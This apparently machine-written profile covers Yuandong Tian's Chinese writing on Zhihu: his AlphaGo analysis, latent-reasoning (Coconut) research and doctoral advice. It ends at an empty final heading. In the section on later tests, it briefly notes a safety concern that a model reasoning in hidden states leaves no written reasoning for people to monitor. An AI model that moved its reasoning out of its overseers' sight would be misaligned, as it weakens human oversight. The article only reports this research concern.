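# Yuandong Tian's Chinese-language writing on Zhihu about research and AI

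## Who is Yuandong Tian, and what has he written in Chinese?

Yuandong Tian (田渊栋) is a machine-learning researcher who spent about a decade at FAIR, the AI research lab at Facebook (later Meta). In 2026 he became a co-founder of the start-up Recursive Superintelligence. He publishes his research in English, but for more than ten years he has also written in Chinese about AI systems, his own papers, doctoral study and working in industry. Much of this writing is on Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer site where users also publish articles in personal columns.

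Tian studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in about 2013. He worked on Google's self-driving car team until 2014, then moved to Facebook. These dates come from *Yuandong Tian AI Research Scientist*, a profile that a language model wrote from his homepage, so they may be off by a year. *Yuandong Tian*, an unofficial copy of that homepage, covers his later career. He became a research scientist director at FAIR, where he worked on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good decisions), planning and the theory of language models. He also led ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero that beat professional Go players while running on a single graphics processor. He received honourable mentions for the Marr Prize in computer vision in 2013 and for outstanding paper at ICML, a leading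 machine-learning conference, in 2021. He left Meta in autumn 2025. He founded Recursive Superintelligence with seven others to work on AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. The company launched publicly in May 2026 and has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, but it has no product.

Tian is also a novelist. In a long conversation with the video podcast Silicon Valley 101, published on the portal NetEase (网易) as *46.5亿估值的RSI新旅途、AI自进化、职场“蒸馏”与当代生存法则* (2026), he was asked why he had chosen the start-up he co-founded. He first said that he wanted to try a different kind of life, since he writes novels and thinks experiencing life matters in itself. He also expects AI teams to become smaller and faster, with less internal friction. Other start-ups had mostly offered him posts such as head of research, while this one made him a co-founder, and he already knew two or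 three of the people there, including his former Meta colleague Tim Rocktäschel.

### How Zhihu works and why researchers write there

Zhihu, which opened in January 2011, is a question-and-answer site similar to Quora. Readers upvote answers they like, which helps those answers rise on the page. Users can also publish articles in a column without answering a question, which suits long technical commentary or an essay in instalments better. Readers can follow writers, so follower and upvote counts give a rough public record of attention.

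In October 2026 the China Science Daily reporter 高 (2026), in *知乎推出“Paper开源计划”*, put Zhihu's science content at 226 million contributions by 42.47 million creators, with 429.4 billion views. She does not say who did the counting, but such figures usually come from the company. The category must also be broad, since a cumulative 42 million science creators is about half the number of people who used the whole site in a typical month of 2024, and most of these creators can hardly be scientists. The average is about 1,900 views per contribution, but this is of little use for judging any one writer because a small share of posts on sites like this usually draws most of the reading.

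Monthly users are a better guide to how many people an author on Zhihu could reach at a given time. *DeepSeek成了知乎的答案*, published by the Chinese trade site 钛媒体 in November 2026, gives a peak of 105.3 million in 2023 and 83 million in 2024. Zhihu then stopped publishing the figure. Its revenue fell by 23.6% in 2025, to 2.749 billion yuan, and by another 5% in the first three quarters of 2026. So Tian's recent texts probably have a smaller audience on the site than they would have had a few years earlier.

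In *知乎诞生的菲尔兹奖答主，知乎是怎么成了科研人根据地的？*, the pseudonymous commentator A股伪解释 (2026) discussed why researchers write on Zhihu, after the mathematician Deng Yu (邓煜) won a Fields Medal in July 2026. Deng had been answering questions for years on Zhihu, where users call him 灯神, roughly "genie of the lamp". When he had results on Hilbert's sixth problem, which asks for an axiomatic treatment of physics, he shared them on Zhihu first and told readers how he had brought his collaborator Ma Xiao into the project. The commentator thinks Deng stays because enough people there can follow his work and find his mistakes, and that money has little to do with it. Good readers attract good writers, whose work attracts more good readers. Long posts are also normal on Zhihu, so mathematicians can include their formulas.

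This is a celebratory opinion piece built on one spectacular case, and the commentator guesses at Deng's motives without any statement from Deng. The guess is plausible, and it would fit someone like Tian, whose technical writing makes sense only to readers who already know what a neural network is.

Zhihu now openly courts such authors. In October 2026 it launched a plug-in that connects a paper's web page to Zhihu users' discussion of it, and it let writers link their accounts to ORCID, the international register of researcher identities. 高 presents the second feature as a way for an anonymous answerer to become a verifiable journal author. The following month, scientists from several fields attended the closing event of Zhihu's science season. 高 (2026) recounts in *2026知乎科学季收官* that one of them, the Nanjing University mathematician Yu Liang (喻良), discussed OpenAI's recent results in mathematics.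 He compared AI to a new instrument that can show mathematicians which route may be passable, and complained that the instrument is rented. These events came too late to have shaped most of Tian's writing, but they show that researchers still treat the site as a place for serious discussion.

Zhihu has also restricted outside access to its posts. In March 2024 its chief executive, Zhou Yuan (周源), complained that AI companies were using answerers' work for training and inference and giving nothing back. In that period, according to 钛媒体, the company blocked Google's and Bing's crawlers, required a login to read the full text of posts and sent garbled characters to unauthorised crawlers. It began to ease these restrictions in February 2025, when it allowed access to several crawlers, including OpenAI's. Since November 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has been able to search Zhihu's answers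 and articles and cite them in its chatbot's replies, with the creator's details and a link.

Because of the closed years, someone without an account is more likely to find a Zhihu text by an author like Tian as a copy on another site, perhaps without its date or comments.

### The texts and their dates

The oldest of his Chinese texts with documented readers is 博士五年总结 ("Summary of five years of a doctorate"), a series of essays on what he had learned about research and choosing a supervisor. It circulates with the date 2013, a good inference from the title and the end of his studies, but the surviving reprint is undated. That reprint is on a personal blog, yage.ai, under *Articles in the Life category*. The blogger introduces Dr Tian as a Carnegie Mellon graduate, calls the essays inspiring, says Tian agreed to the reprint, and gives numbered links to at least three original posts.

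The wording of that notice is a small clue to the reprint's date. The blogger calls Tian a doctor, so the reprint cannot predate his degree. The blogger also identifies him only by his university, without mentioning Facebook or Go, the board game that later made his work known to a wider public. Someone introducing him after 2016 would probably have mentioned one or the other, so the reprint likely dates from the first years after his doctorate.

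It is unclear whether the essays first appeared on Zhihu, because the notice does not name the site. Zhihu had been open for two years by 2013, so Tian could have posted them there, but he may equally have posted them elsewhere and moved them to a Zhihu column later. Until someone matches the blogger's links to dated originals, "Tian's doctoral essays" is a safer description than "Tian's Zhihu essays".

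Tian built the Go program DarkForest at Facebook in 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the Chinese journal *Acta Automatica Sinica* (自动化学报) published his analysis of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March of that year. This article is the easiest of his Chinese writings to cite because it has a fixed text and a volume number. It also reached a more academic audience than a column would have. An earlier version may well have appeared online, and if so, its date would show how quickly he worked out his analysis.

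The explanations of his own papers are harder to date, but each must be later than the start of the research it describes. His group's project on latent reasoning, in which a language model reasons in its internal number vectors without writing the steps out in words, dates from late 2024, so he cannot have explained it before then. Each yearly review can be dated to the last weeks of the year it covers or the start of the next, but that doesn't establish where he first posted it or whether he changed it afterwards.

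There is also an essay series titled 求道之人，不问寒暑, roughly "Those who seek the Way do not ask whether it is cold or hot". It is unclear when and where the series first appeared, or how it relates to the doctoral essays. The two could overlap, or one could be a later continuation of the other. The titles alone are not enough to tell whether they are separate bodies of advice.

Tian's interviews belong in the chronology because they record his views in Chinese and are clearly dated. Silicon Valley 101 spoke to him soon after he left Meta and again for the June 2026 conversation. These interviews are often better evidence than his essays of what he thought in a particular month. An essay he drafted alone is better evidence of how he builds an argument, because in the interviews he was speaking, an interviewer chose the subjects, and the 网易 text is adapted from a video.

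### Who read them

The reprint on yage.ai is the best direct evidence of a reader. The site's owner asked Tian for permission, and the notice is still online. Neighbouring posts show that the owner took a course on founding start-ups, worried about managing time and thought hard about meetings with a supervisor. These details suggest a graduate student or someone close to that life, the audience for essays on surviving a doctorate. The same blogger sent another article, on the qualities of successful doctoral students, to a mailing list and then published the discussion. Such advice evidently also spread among students through channels that Zhihu's view counts would not include.

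Still, this one blog shows only that a reader was impressed enough to preserve the essays, not how many others read them.

Press coverage suggests a much larger audience, although more for Tian himself than for his essays. The host of Silicon Valley 101 recalls that some of his conclusions from the first interview spread well beyond the programme's usual audience, especially a remark about large language models as a "pessimistic future". The introduction to the second interview describes him as a former FAIR research director whom AI companies and headhunters had pursued, then turns to his new company's valuation, without mentioning Zhihu. People may well have looked up the essays because they had already heard of him as a researcher from Meta, rather than hearing of him through the essays.

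Some of Tian's Chinese readers can also find him outside Zhihu. In *Topology of "China AI"*, the writer Afra interviews an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, who describes starting his day by scrolling through X and moving on to arguments on LessWrong, an English-language forum much concerned with AI. He is only one example, and Afra describes him as unusually international. But readers like him could follow Tian's English posts on X directly, so the audiences of Zhihu and X must overlap to some degree.

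Follower and upvote totals from Tian's Zhihu account would be the obvious next measure. Dated totals would be best, because a count from 2026 would combine readers who came for Go, for doctoral advice and for the news about Meta. Upvotes on individual texts would separate those groups better, though an upvote shows only that someone liked a piece when they read it.

There is very little evidence that the essays changed how anyone worked. The closest is that the yage.ai blogger found them deeply inspiring. The blogger's own notes on research recommend talking to supervisors and collaborators and thinking a problem through before starting on it, and Tian also urges readers in his series to talk to others and to think every day. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because many supervisors give their students the same advice and the blogger does not credit Tian for it. Much better evidence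 would be a student who described dropping a project or changing a routine because of one of the essays, or an engineer who traced a design decision to Tian's account of AlphaGo.

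## How does he explain AlphaGo, his own papers and reasoning in language models?

Tian's article on AlphaGo is the clearest example of how he explains a technical system to Chinese readers. *Acta Automatica Sinica* received it on 14 April 2016, about a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and printed it in May with the English title *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016). The journal text doesn't mention an earlier version on Zhihu, but phrases such as 说实话 ("to be honest") sound more like an online column than a journal article, which is weak evidence that one existed.

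Tian wrote about AlphaGo as a competitor. His Go program, DarkForest, had the same basic design, so he could compare several of DeepMind's published numbers with the results of his own attempts to build the same parts.

### The four parts of AlphaGo

The policy network takes the current position and gives each of the board's 361 points a score, with better moves scoring higher. AlphaGo's team trained theirs to predict the next move in games between strong players. Tian trained DarkForest's to predict the next three moves, because predicting the replies as well gives the network more to learn from. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) reports that networks trained to predict two or three moves had win rates 10 to 15 percentage points higher against Pachi, an open-source Go program, than a network trained to predict one. Training on more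 than three moves added little. Tian says the three-move network was about as good as the one AlphaGo's team obtained through self-play, but he gives no head-to-head result.

Tian compares a policy network without search to an expert making offhand moves. The network has a good feel for the whole board but can't judge what a move is worth. DarkForest's network would fight over worthless captures, leave a local battle at the wrong moment and misjudge what Go players call life and death, which is whether the opponent could capture a group of stones.

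The second part, fast rollout, also picks moves, but with far less computation. It matches small patterns of stones near the last move and combines them using a simple statistical formula of the kind advertising systems use to rank results. AlphaGo's version took 2 microseconds per move and matched expert players' moves 24.2% of the time. The policy network matched them 57% of the time but took about 2 milliseconds, a thousand times as long.

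Fast rollout is useful because a program can't search Go to the end. Chess programs can roughly score a position by adding up the value of the pieces, but this doesn't work in Go. A Go program can instead play the position out quickly and use the result as an estimate. The estimate improves if the moves are better, or if they are chosen faster so that the program can average more playouts. Rollouts also make use of the CPUs while the policy network is computing its output.

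Tian tried to reproduce this part in February and March 2016. He reached about 30% accuracy at 6 to 7 microseconds per move, but his program as a whole was weaker than AlphaGo. Tian and Zhu describe a version with 25.1% accuracy at 4 to 5 microseconds, which worked less well in their program than Pachi's handwritten rules.

His explanation is that average accuracy is the wrong measure. If a rollout gets one critical move wrong and a living group dies, the final score is wrong however good the other moves were. The two failed attempts fit this explanation, since both matched or beat AlphaGo's 24.2% accuracy. But both were also two or three times slower, so fewer rollouts may explain some of the gap. He says the developers of Zen and CrazyStone, two leading Go programs, told him they had spent years writing rules for such critical situations by hand. DeepMind had published how many patterns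 it used but not what they were, so he could not tell how its team had solved the problem.

The value network estimates which side will win without playing the game out. Tian considered it the hardest part to train, because each position gives it only one number to learn from. In his experience, training hardly converged unless he copied the first layers from a policy network. Such a network can also easily memorise games, because two positions from the same game may differ by one stone and have the same winner. AlphaGo's team therefore took only one position from each game and needed 30 million games of self-play. Tian guessed that the team had scored these games by Chinese rules and had therefore asked to play Lee under the same rules.

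Monte Carlo tree search combines AlphaGo's other parts. AlphaGo started with the moves its policy network preferred, then relied more on the win rates it found as it explored each move. With enough time, it could therefore find an important move that the network had scored poorly. DarkForest searched only its network's top three or five moves, so it would never examine a move ranked lower.

Tian also credits DarkForest with some influence on the field. He put its policy network on a public Go server in August 2015, and by March 2016 six of the eight finalists at a computer Go tournament in Japan used deep networks. The timing is consistent with his claim, but other teams also had good reason to copy the methods in DeepMind's AlphaGo paper, published that January.

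### What the ratings show

DeepMind ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. Tian reprints the results as Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins.

| Policy network | Value network | Fast rollout | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
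| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

Removing the value network lowers AlphaGo's rating by 474 Elo points, which Tian rounds to 480. By the usual Elo formula, the full program would win about 94% of its games against that version. Tian says removing the policy network lowers the rating by 800 to 1,000 points. This fits the full program, which drops by 813, and the version that judges positions by rollouts alone, which drops by 959. He doesn't mention the version that judges positions by the value network alone, which drops by only 522. So the policy network was very important, but how important depended on the rest of the program.

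Rollouts alone earned a higher rating (2,416) than the value network alone (2,177), but the program that averaged the two reached 2,890. Tian concludes that the methods complement each other, and the ratings support this, since averaging would have gained little if both had made the same mistakes. He also thinks the value network matters more early in the game, when play is peaceful, and rollouts matter more in complicated fights. That is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it because they cover whole games.

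### The game AlphaGo lost

AlphaGo's team gave the version that played Lee an Elo rating of 4,500. The article gives Lee's as 350, presumably a misprint for 3,500. Tian points out that such a gap implies a win rate between 99% and 100%, so the match should have ended 5–0. But even with a 99% chance of winning each game, AlphaGo would lose at least one game in about 5% of five-game matches, so a single loss was a reason to look for a weakness but didn't prove there was one.

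He suggests several causes. The rating came entirely from games between versions of AlphaGo, which may all have shared a flaw that none of them could exploit. The value network had also learned from self-play games, in which the networks playing often made elementary life-and-death errors. If both sides misplayed a fight, the game's result would train the value network to misjudge the position. The published program always gave the value network half the weight in judging a position, so rollouts could not fully correct a bad estimate. He had heard an unconfirmed report that the March version gave it even more weight.

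Lee won the fourth game after a surprising wedge at move 78. For more than ten moves afterwards AlphaGo still estimated that it was far ahead. Tian thinks its value network may have misjudged the position until Lee killed a large group on the right. He also ran the position through DarkForest's policy network, which ranked Lee's move 31st. If AlphaGo's network ranked it similarly low, the search would have spent little time on it and might have missed the correct reply.

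DarkForest's ranking is a measurement, and DeepMind had published the value network's training method and weight. The rest of Tian's explanation is conjecture, and he marks it as such by repeatedly writing 可能 ("possibly"). He had no access to AlphaGo's search during the game, so he used DarkForest's network as a stand-in for AlphaGo's.

### Learning Go from scratch

At the end of the article, Tian discusses DeepMind's plan to train a Go program without any human games. He expected this to be very hard because Go is so difficult. He wrote that Go programs built on deep networks had needed large numbers of high-level games from the start, and that without a thousand years of human play there would be no Go AI. He also thought reinforcement learning had played a smaller part in AlphaGo than people imagined, mostly by supplying better examples for ordinary training.

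DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero 18 months later. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented it as a step towards algorithms that reach superhuman performance with no human input. The program began with no knowledge of Go strategy and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), took three days to teach itself advanced strategies that human players had never found. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

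Tian's forecast was too pessimistic but not plainly false, since he had set no date and had not called the task impossible. He was wrong that such programs need human games. He also thought that professionals, unlike AI, could learn to play on a larger board in a few dozen games. AlphaGo Zero did not disprove that contrast, since it played about five million games against itself.

In Synced's *AlphaGo Zero*, an English adaptation of his comments, he said the AlphaGo Zero paper was much better than the 2016 one and would become a classic. He had not expected five million games to be enough, especially with only 1,600 rollouts per move. Those games covered about 10⁹ of some 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and the original value network alone had needed 30 million games.

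His explanation was that convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns all over an image or a board, happen to suit the rules of Go. Earlier attempts at self-play had made little progress because researchers used hand-designed features and a simple linear model. He warned against expecting the same success elsewhere and said neural networks might be a poor fit for protein folding, for example. But in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network, predicted many protein structures with close to experimental accuracy. It learned mainly from known structures, not from self-play, so it did not test his narrower doubt about self-play outside games.

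### Reasoning without words

More recently, Tian worked on latent reasoning at Meta. This account of that work relies on English papers he wrote with colleagues, not on his own explanation in Chinese, and the papers don't show which ideas were his.

A language model normally reasons by writing out steps. For each word, it computes a hidden state (a long list of numbers), turns this into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one and feeds that word back in as the next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the hidden state itself back in, so the model doesn't have to choose a word. They call each hidden state used this way a continuous thought.

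Training starts with ordinary written solutions. At each later stage, continuous thoughts replace one more written step, starting from the first. The model is scored only on the remaining text, so a thought has to help predict what follows but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced. The gradual schedule was essential, since a model trained only on the final stage did no better than one that answered without reasoning.

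Tian and his coauthors tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The tests included GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, and ProsQA, which they designed themselves. In each ProsQA problem, the model is given a network of made-up facts ("every dax is a wug") and must pick which of two conclusions follows.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
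| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's schedule, with placeholder tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's schedule, with no thoughts at all | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Coconut did much better than written reasoning on ProsQA while generating about 14 tokens instead of 49. The researchers attributed this to a kind of breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several possible next steps open in one thought and rules some out in later ones. In one example, the model first gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a concept called "lempus". After another thought, it gave 0.87 to a concept on a different branch.

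The last two rows are a problem for this explanation. A model with no thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so the training schedule accounted for nearly all the gain. The thoughts seem to have helped on arithmetic, but Coconut still scored well below written reasoning.

### The theory of superposition

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025; Tian is the last author) showed mathematically how a continuous thought could carry out such a search. The problem uses a network of nodes with one-way links, a starting node and two candidate destinations, only one of which can be reached.

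Give every node v its own vector u_v, at right angles to all the others, and let V_c be the set of nodes within c steps of the start. Their construction makes the thought after c steps equal to

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c.

If A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E, the first thought is an equal mixture of A, B and C, whereas a written step could follow only one of the links from A. The second thought is a mixture of all five. The paper calls these mixtures superpositions, by analogy with quantum mechanics.

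A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, needs only two layers to do this. The first copies the start and end of each link into one place. The second finds the links that start at a node already in the mixture and adds their end points. A filter then removes faint traces of other nodes and makes the weights equal again. Finally, the model compares the two candidates with the mixture and picks the one that the mixture contains.

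The number of thoughts needed is at most D, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. The best known method for a transformer of fixed depth that reasons in words takes on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes. For 100 nodes and D = 6, that is at most 6 thoughts, compared with roughly 10,000 written steps. The paper leaves open whether written reasoning could do better, so it doesn't prove that continuous thoughts are fundamentally more efficient.

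They also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems of three or four steps. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with continuous thoughts. With written reasoning, the same model reached about 75% and a 12-layer model reached 83%, while guessing would give 50%. The continuous thoughts resembled reachable nodes more than unreachable ones, even though training had shown the model only one correct path per problem. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. Under certain assumptions, training limits how strongly a simplified two-layer model favours any one link, so the model keeps representing several paths.

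### What later tests found

Researchers found in 2026 that whether models use continuous thoughts in this way depends heavily on how they were trained. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) repeated the original method with GPT-2 and three newer small models. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated at the first step, which suggests that these models worked it out directly from the question and then carried it through the later steps.

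Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. Their thoughts kept some probability on alternative next steps, as the theory predicts, and removing them cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. That is far below chance, so part of the drop probably comes from giving the model unfamiliar input. Even so, the result supports the 2025 theory for the kind of model its authors had trained. The researchers suggest that ordinary pretraining discourages superposition because it rewards a model for settling on one next word.

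Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, re-examined the signs of breadth-first search and found the same pattern in a model that used placeholder tokens and never fed its hidden states back. The pattern is therefore not evidence that continuous thoughts perform a search. Removing Coconut's thoughts barely changed its accuracy on ProsQA (98.0% to 97.8%) but reduced its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. The model clearly depends on its thoughts for arithmetic, though the researchers found little sign that those thoughts held several alternatives at once. They also raise a safety concern, since a model that reasons in hidden states leaves no written reasoning for people to monitor.

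*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) provides further evidence that Coconut is prone to shortcuts. Researchers planted misleading clues in the training data for a question-answering task. The resulting model scored almost 100% when the clues pointed to the right answer and nearly zero when they pointed to a wrong one. Its reliance on the clues rose sharply once continuous thoughts replaced written steps, but the model had also received more training by then, so the thoughts may not be the only cause.

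Training Coconut differently can remove its shortcut on ProsQA. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a test that adds random noise to the model's thoughts. The original Coconut scored 97.8% with or without noise, so the content of its thoughts hardly mattered. The researchers then reused data from earlier training stages and had the model predict only the next step. With both changes, the model scored 93.6% without noise, slightly below the original, but only 4.4% with noise, which shows that it depended on its thoughts.

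## What does he advise about doing research and a PhD?

Tian's doctoral essays, *博士五年总结* (2013), have five parts, on research, writing, talks, planning and how he had changed, plus a supplement on careers. A full copy on a personal GitHub site is dated September 2013, which fits Tian's description of a 2010 conference talk as three years in the past.

Tian says the most important thing he learned was how to carry out something large, and that this takes a calm mind (心要静下来). He compares people who spend their days reacting to news and social media to tourists who visit famous sights and bring home only something to talk about. Calm also helps beginners, who have no method at first and waste effort. Those who grow impatient and give up never gain the experience that would have made them efficient. He advises beginners to sit down and work through each failure.

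### A theory that took three attempts

His main example is the theory in the last part of his thesis. He first tried to develop it in 2010, encouraged because one of his papers had been chosen for an oral presentation for the first time. Conferences reserve these for a small share of accepted papers. After four or five months he had no results, and with a deadline close he had to ask his supervisor for a different topic.

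He tried again in 2011, during an internship at Microsoft Research. This time he assumed the theory needed an objective function (a formula that scores every possible solution) and a way of finding the best score. He got some results, but the approach was wrong, and he turned the work into an application so that he would have something to show for the internship. Early in 2013, after submitting the last conference paper of his doctorate, he noticed that the theory was closely connected to his earlier research, and that connection gave him a theory he was happy with.

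Tian presents this as a lesson in patience and method, but it could equally show the value of putting a problem aside. He dropped the theory twice, and the third attempt succeeded because he had other results to connect it to. A student who had worked on nothing else since 2010 might have had no such results. One success also doesn't show how often a third attempt works after two failures. In the supplement, Tian says nobody can tell whether a person who persists is close to a breakthrough or going further down a dead end.

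### Four habits

Tian first recommends choosing a problem you care about. A supervisor who isn't involved in every detail has only a vague intuition about the answer, so the student has to find the exact answer and discover where the supervisor's intuition was wrong. A student with no drive to explore will find only what the supervisor could already see. He therefore advises against a doctorate for people who like following instructions, or whose family wants the degree more than they do. Those who mainly want to know more about a field would do better with a master's.

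The second habit is to think about the problem every day. This is hard at first, and he describes losing sleep, or waking up with a solution that turned out to be completely wrong. With practice, he says, a researcher learns which parts of a problem are critical and where to stop safely, like a save point in a game. The researcher can then think about the problem in spare moments, though he warns against doing this while driving.

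Tian's third piece of advice is to write ideas down. He compares a person who only thinks to a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed amount of memory) and a person who also takes notes to a Turing machine (one with unlimited memory). Writing may turn an ordinary idea into a result or quickly expose the flaw in a promising one. Notes also make it easier to resume work the next day and give the writer a sense of having finished something.

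The fourth habit is to read selectively. Tian suggests reading a few of the most important papers in a field carefully, then working out which methods most people use and where those methods are weak. After that, he skims new papers and guesses what comes next. This saves time and helps him find ideas others have missed. He concedes it doesn't sound very rigorous, but says life is short.

By contrast, *10 Tips for Research and a PhD*, a list for students of machine learning and language processing, starts with "Read broadly". A student could follow both pieces of advice by skimming papers from many fields. But guessing works best on papers that follow a familiar pattern, so someone who reads only in Tian's way could miss the unusual paper that matters most.

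### Writing a paper

Tian thinks the biggest weakness in Chinese researchers' papers is organisation. He considers English a smaller problem, because a paper needs only about high-school English and many non-native speakers win best-paper awards.

He names two faults in writing papers, both of which he had committed himself. One is 挤牙膏, "squeezing toothpaste", which means padding a paper with sentences that repeat the same point. He suspects that Chinese students learn this from school essays with a minimum length. The other is writing a technical report, which lists what the researchers did and the results but never explains why they did it, when the method works or where it fails. He blames both on not thinking hard enough. An author describing a standard optimisation method, for example, may have only two formulas, but can also explain where to start, how large each step should be, how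 quickly the method converges and which parts could run in parallel.

Fixing these faults should get a paper accepted, but Tian says it needs a larger framework to stand out. He compares two ways of presenting a similar advance. The first is to say that adding a new feature suited to the data gave better results. The second is to propose a framework that unifies many earlier methods and lets the algorithm find new features by itself. He expects the second to do better, because industry pays for results while academics want a simple theory of their field. A good paper should therefore give its own view of the field, show where earlier work fits and use that view to solve a real problem. A thesis is at least two or three such papers that share a consistent view.

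Tian admits that this can sound like a game of bluff, particularly in a practical field like computer vision. But he argues that building a framework makes researchers organise what they already know, which can show them new connections. Some of these are coincidences, but others lead to better understanding. He also says, with a smile, that a grand framework helps a student publish a lot and graduate early.

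This advice is more about impressing reviewers than about finding out what works, and Tian's own career shows that the two can differ. His 2015 DarkForest paper, which trained a network to predict the next three moves in Go, was close to the kind of work that impresses reviewers. Xue (2024), looking back on a doctorate in Singapore before joining Google DeepMind, calls solid engineering the foundation of cutting-edge AI research and thinks most research students underrate it. When Xue started out, many papers tried to make models more like humans, but the more influential work now grows out of engineering. Tian's advice fits his later theoretical papers better than it fits engineering work.

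His advice on revision is better supported. He says reorganising a paper often leads to a new understanding of the research, which changes what the paper should emphasise and so requires another revision. The night before a deadline in 2013, his supervisor said the organisation still wasn't right and suggested not submitting. Tian rewrote the paper overnight. A reviewer later called it very well written, and ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference, chose it for an oral presentation. ICCV also awards the Marr Prize, so Tian's honourable mention for the prize that year was probably for the same paper.

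### Giving a talk

Tian describes himself as an introvert who once stood for five minutes in a school English class, unable to answer a question. His best score on the speaking section of the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, was 19 out of 30.

His first conference talk was at CVPR, another leading computer-vision conference, in 2010. He spent two months doing nothing but preparing for it. In the first month he removed every formula from the slides and built a simple story. In the second he rewrote and rehearsed his script, marking which words to stress. He gave the talk to about a thousand people while staring at the ceiling. He prepared his second talk in about two weeks, and by the end of that talk he was looking at the audience and improvising. He sees the two months as what it took to lose a fear he had had for over a decade, though few students could spend that long on one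 talk.

He advises building a talk around one theme and keeping only the details that serve it. A trick that improves accuracy by 5% belongs in a talk about a high-performance system but probably not in one about the statistics of the data. Students find these cuts painful because they tend to think that whatever took them longest matters most.

Tian tests the story by giving the talk without notes and within the time limit. A speaker without a script has only slightly more "available memory" than the listeners, so if the speaker gets lost, the audience certainly will. Reading from a script hides this problem. Each slide should make one small point, and he redoes any slide whose point isn't clear after ten seconds.

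### Planning the day

Tian begins by estimating that an adult has about 300,000 waking hours left, of which perhaps a fifth, or 60,000, are free for their own goals. He estimates that becoming a leading expert takes at least tens of thousands of hours. The figures are rough, but he uses them only to show that students have less time than they might think.

He nevertheless keeps his daily plan loose. He picks one or two important tasks, finishes them and treats everything else as optional. An hour-by-hour plan soon fails because programs have bugs and people interrupt, and repeated failure makes the planner give up. With a loose plan, finishing a task feels like a reward. He thinks how often someone works on something matters more than how much they get done each day.

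He makes an exception for work that is nearly finished. He collected ideas and experiments for a paper over a long period, then spent the last week to month writing it up. He wrote a novel the same way, drafting separate scenes for years and joining them in about three weeks.

Tian also insists on rest. He slept seven to eight hours a night, and every other day he ran five kilometres, swam one or played an hour of squash or badminton. He says he was always asleep by midnight, but there must have been at least one exception, the night he rewrote the paper.

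### Choosing a supervisor

Tian's first choice of supervisor fell through. An older student then recommended someone who worked on unrelated problems but was a good person and an excellent writer and speaker. Tian came to agree that a supervisor's character and ability to communicate matter more than the research topic.

Tian and his supervisor were interested in different topics, so he first found a problem that suited them both, handling images distorted by moving water. It drew on his supervisor's background in physics, but Tian's approach was closer to mainstream computer vision. After publishing that work in 2009, he gradually moved towards his own interests. He advises students to do this early, because a supervisor who is unhappy with their progress after the third year will narrow the topic and demand papers.

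This worked because his supervisor allowed it. Chen Jing (陈静), who earned a doctorate in computer science at McGill University in Canada, describes a worse experience in *毕业随笔* ("Notes on graduating"). Chen designed hardware for computing mathematical functions, which was far from the supervisor's field, and received almost no research funding from him. Chen also blames the slowness and risk of hardware work and the supervisor's doubts about a student from a less prestigious university. Still, funding is a good reason to care about a supervisor's topic, and Tian doesn't discuss it.

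His rule for dealing with difficulties is 不抱怨，不解释, "no complaining, no explaining". He knows that supervisors can be unhelpful, data can be poor and computers can break, but he thinks students should do what they can and study their own mistakes. This is sensible advice for a student stuck on a proof, but much worse for one whose supervisor is abusive or keeps delaying graduation, since that student may need to complain to the department.

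The rule also suits supervisors. In *周末随笔* ("Weekend notes"), a supervisor at Xiamen University gives students nearly the same instruction, not to make excuses or blame others, and is puzzled that some mistake strict standards for harshness. Tian's emphasis on character should help a student avoid a bad supervisor, but he doesn't say when to leave one.

### Building a career

In the supplement, Tian warns that no job is permanent. A company that pays well today may lay people off in five or ten years, when they have children and ageing parents to support. He therefore recommends skills that gain value with age, such as writing and communication, systematic knowledge, experience with real problems and a deep understanding of basic tools. He would avoid well-paid jobs that require working late into the night but teach nothing lasting, because younger people can always do them for less.

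Tian thinks people who enjoy 30 to 50% of their time at work should stay where they are. He advises anyone who wants to change fields to do their current job well first, then let the new subject grow from an interest into a hobby, then a side job, and finally their main job. At each stage they can go back if something goes wrong.

He is cautious about moving into a new field because experts notice things that beginners can't see. A programmer spots a missing semicolon at once but may not understand why a line in a portrait is too hard. He advises people to ask before switching whether they could develop an expert's eye in the time they have. For someone who can't decide whether to continue, his only test is whether the work itself ever makes them happy. He puts achievement second because it comes late and depends on other people's more or less random judgements.

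### The case against starting a doctorate

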